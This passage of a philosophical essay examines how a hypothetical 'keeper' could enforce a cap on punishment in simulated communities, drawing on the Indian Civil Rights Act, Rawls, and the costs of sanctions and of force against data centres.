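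The U.S. Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that Congress had deliberately provided no federal remedy except habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify holding someone. The Court never decided whether the rule was fair. Tribal courts became the proper forum for other complaints under the Act, and *The Utmost Rights and Interests of the Indian* (2025) examines how they have interpreted it.

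A keeper could adopt a similar division, reviewing imprisonment and leaving membership, marriage and worship to the community. But that division can leave a person without a remedy. *Interpretation of Detention* explains that a person can use habeas corpus only if the tribe's action counts as a "detention", and not every tribe offers its own remedies. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that permanent banishment counted, but another decided in 2017 that temporary exclusion from tribal land did not.

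Many tribal leaders object to the Act because an outside power imposed it. Congress had taken their land and suppressed their religions, and then told them how to treat prisoners. Kymlicka notes that many of these leaders accept human rights and would answer to an international tribunal, but don't want to answer to the courts of the people who conquered them. A keeper could meet part of this objection by giving every community a share in choosing the judges.

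Tribes have also complained that the limits are too low for violent crimes, especially when federal prosecutors decline to take a case. The limits also don't bind the federal government. Merle Denezpi served 140 days for an assault under the law of the Ute Mountain Ute Tribe, and a federal court then gave him 30 years for the same attack. The Supreme Court upheld the second prosecution in 2022. The keeper's cap should avoid this problem by binding everyone, including the keeper. The Act is good evidence that a cap can coexist with self-government for decades, but it does little to show that imposing one this way is fair.

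### Review, sanctions and force

Review of detention is the mildest way to enforce a cap, because it deals with one prisoner at a time and leaves the rest of the community alone. The keeper's court would order the jailer to pause the prisoner, hand over his records and justify the sentence. The pause has to come first. Federal courts sometimes expect prisoners to try every tribal remedy before applying for federal review, but the sentence in the murder case would be over before anyone had tried even one of those remedies. A prisoner shut in a simulation can't write to a judge, so inspectors, relatives or another instance of him should be able to apply on his behalf.

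If a jailer ignored the court, the keeper could impose sanctions, such as cutting off the community's trade or its supply of computing hardware. Broad sanctions mostly hurt people who had no part in the offence. Sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished ordinary Iraqis and left Saddam Hussein in power. A community short of hardware might similarly keep its hell running and run its dissidents more slowly instead. Narrower sanctions, such as freezing the judges' assets, would be fairer but easier to evade.

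Rawls imagined a society like that of the Aztecs, which is harmless to its neighbours but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them. He thought outsiders should first explain that nobody will cooperate with it while this continues, then try sanctions. Force would be justified, in his view, if the violations are egregious and sanctions fail.

Force against a computer needn't kill anyone. If the keeper cuts the power and the stored files survive, everyone inside simply stops and can resume later. But if the files don't survive, the keeper may have killed thousands of people. The jailers might also retaliate. Let *S* be the suffering that force could prevent, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *C* the expected suffering that the attack itself causes, and *q* the chance that the jailers respond by inflicting further suffering *R*. Force then reduces expected suffering only if

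*pS* > *C* + *qR*.

Suppose that 1,000 prisoners each have 1,000 years of pain left, so *S* is a million person-years. An attack with an even chance of success would prevent an expected 500,000 of them. If there is a 10% chance that the jailers retaliate by tormenting 10,000 copies for 1,000 years each, retaliation would add an expected million. The attack would then, on average, do more harm than good even if nobody died in it.

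Jailers need little time to retaliate. If the copies run at a million times normal speed, an hour's warning is enough to make each one suffer for 114 years. This counts against Rawls's gradual approach, because jailers under sanctions would know that an attack may follow. But a keeper that never attacked communities with hostages would encourage every cruel community to hold some. *S* should therefore include the suffering that an attack deters elsewhere, though this is the hardest part to estimate.

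Small breaches of the cap would hardly ever justify the risk of using force. If the cap is 20 years and a community holds murderers in decent conditions for 22, force could spare each of them at most two years of confinement.

The keeper's inspectors might also mistake unfeeling characters for prisoners, and if the keeper destroyed a data centre as a result, it could not bring the residents back. The argument from error that supports the cap therefore also limits how the keeper may enforce it. The keeper should pause machines and copy their files before doing anything permanent, and let the community challenge the inspectors' findings while everyone is paused.
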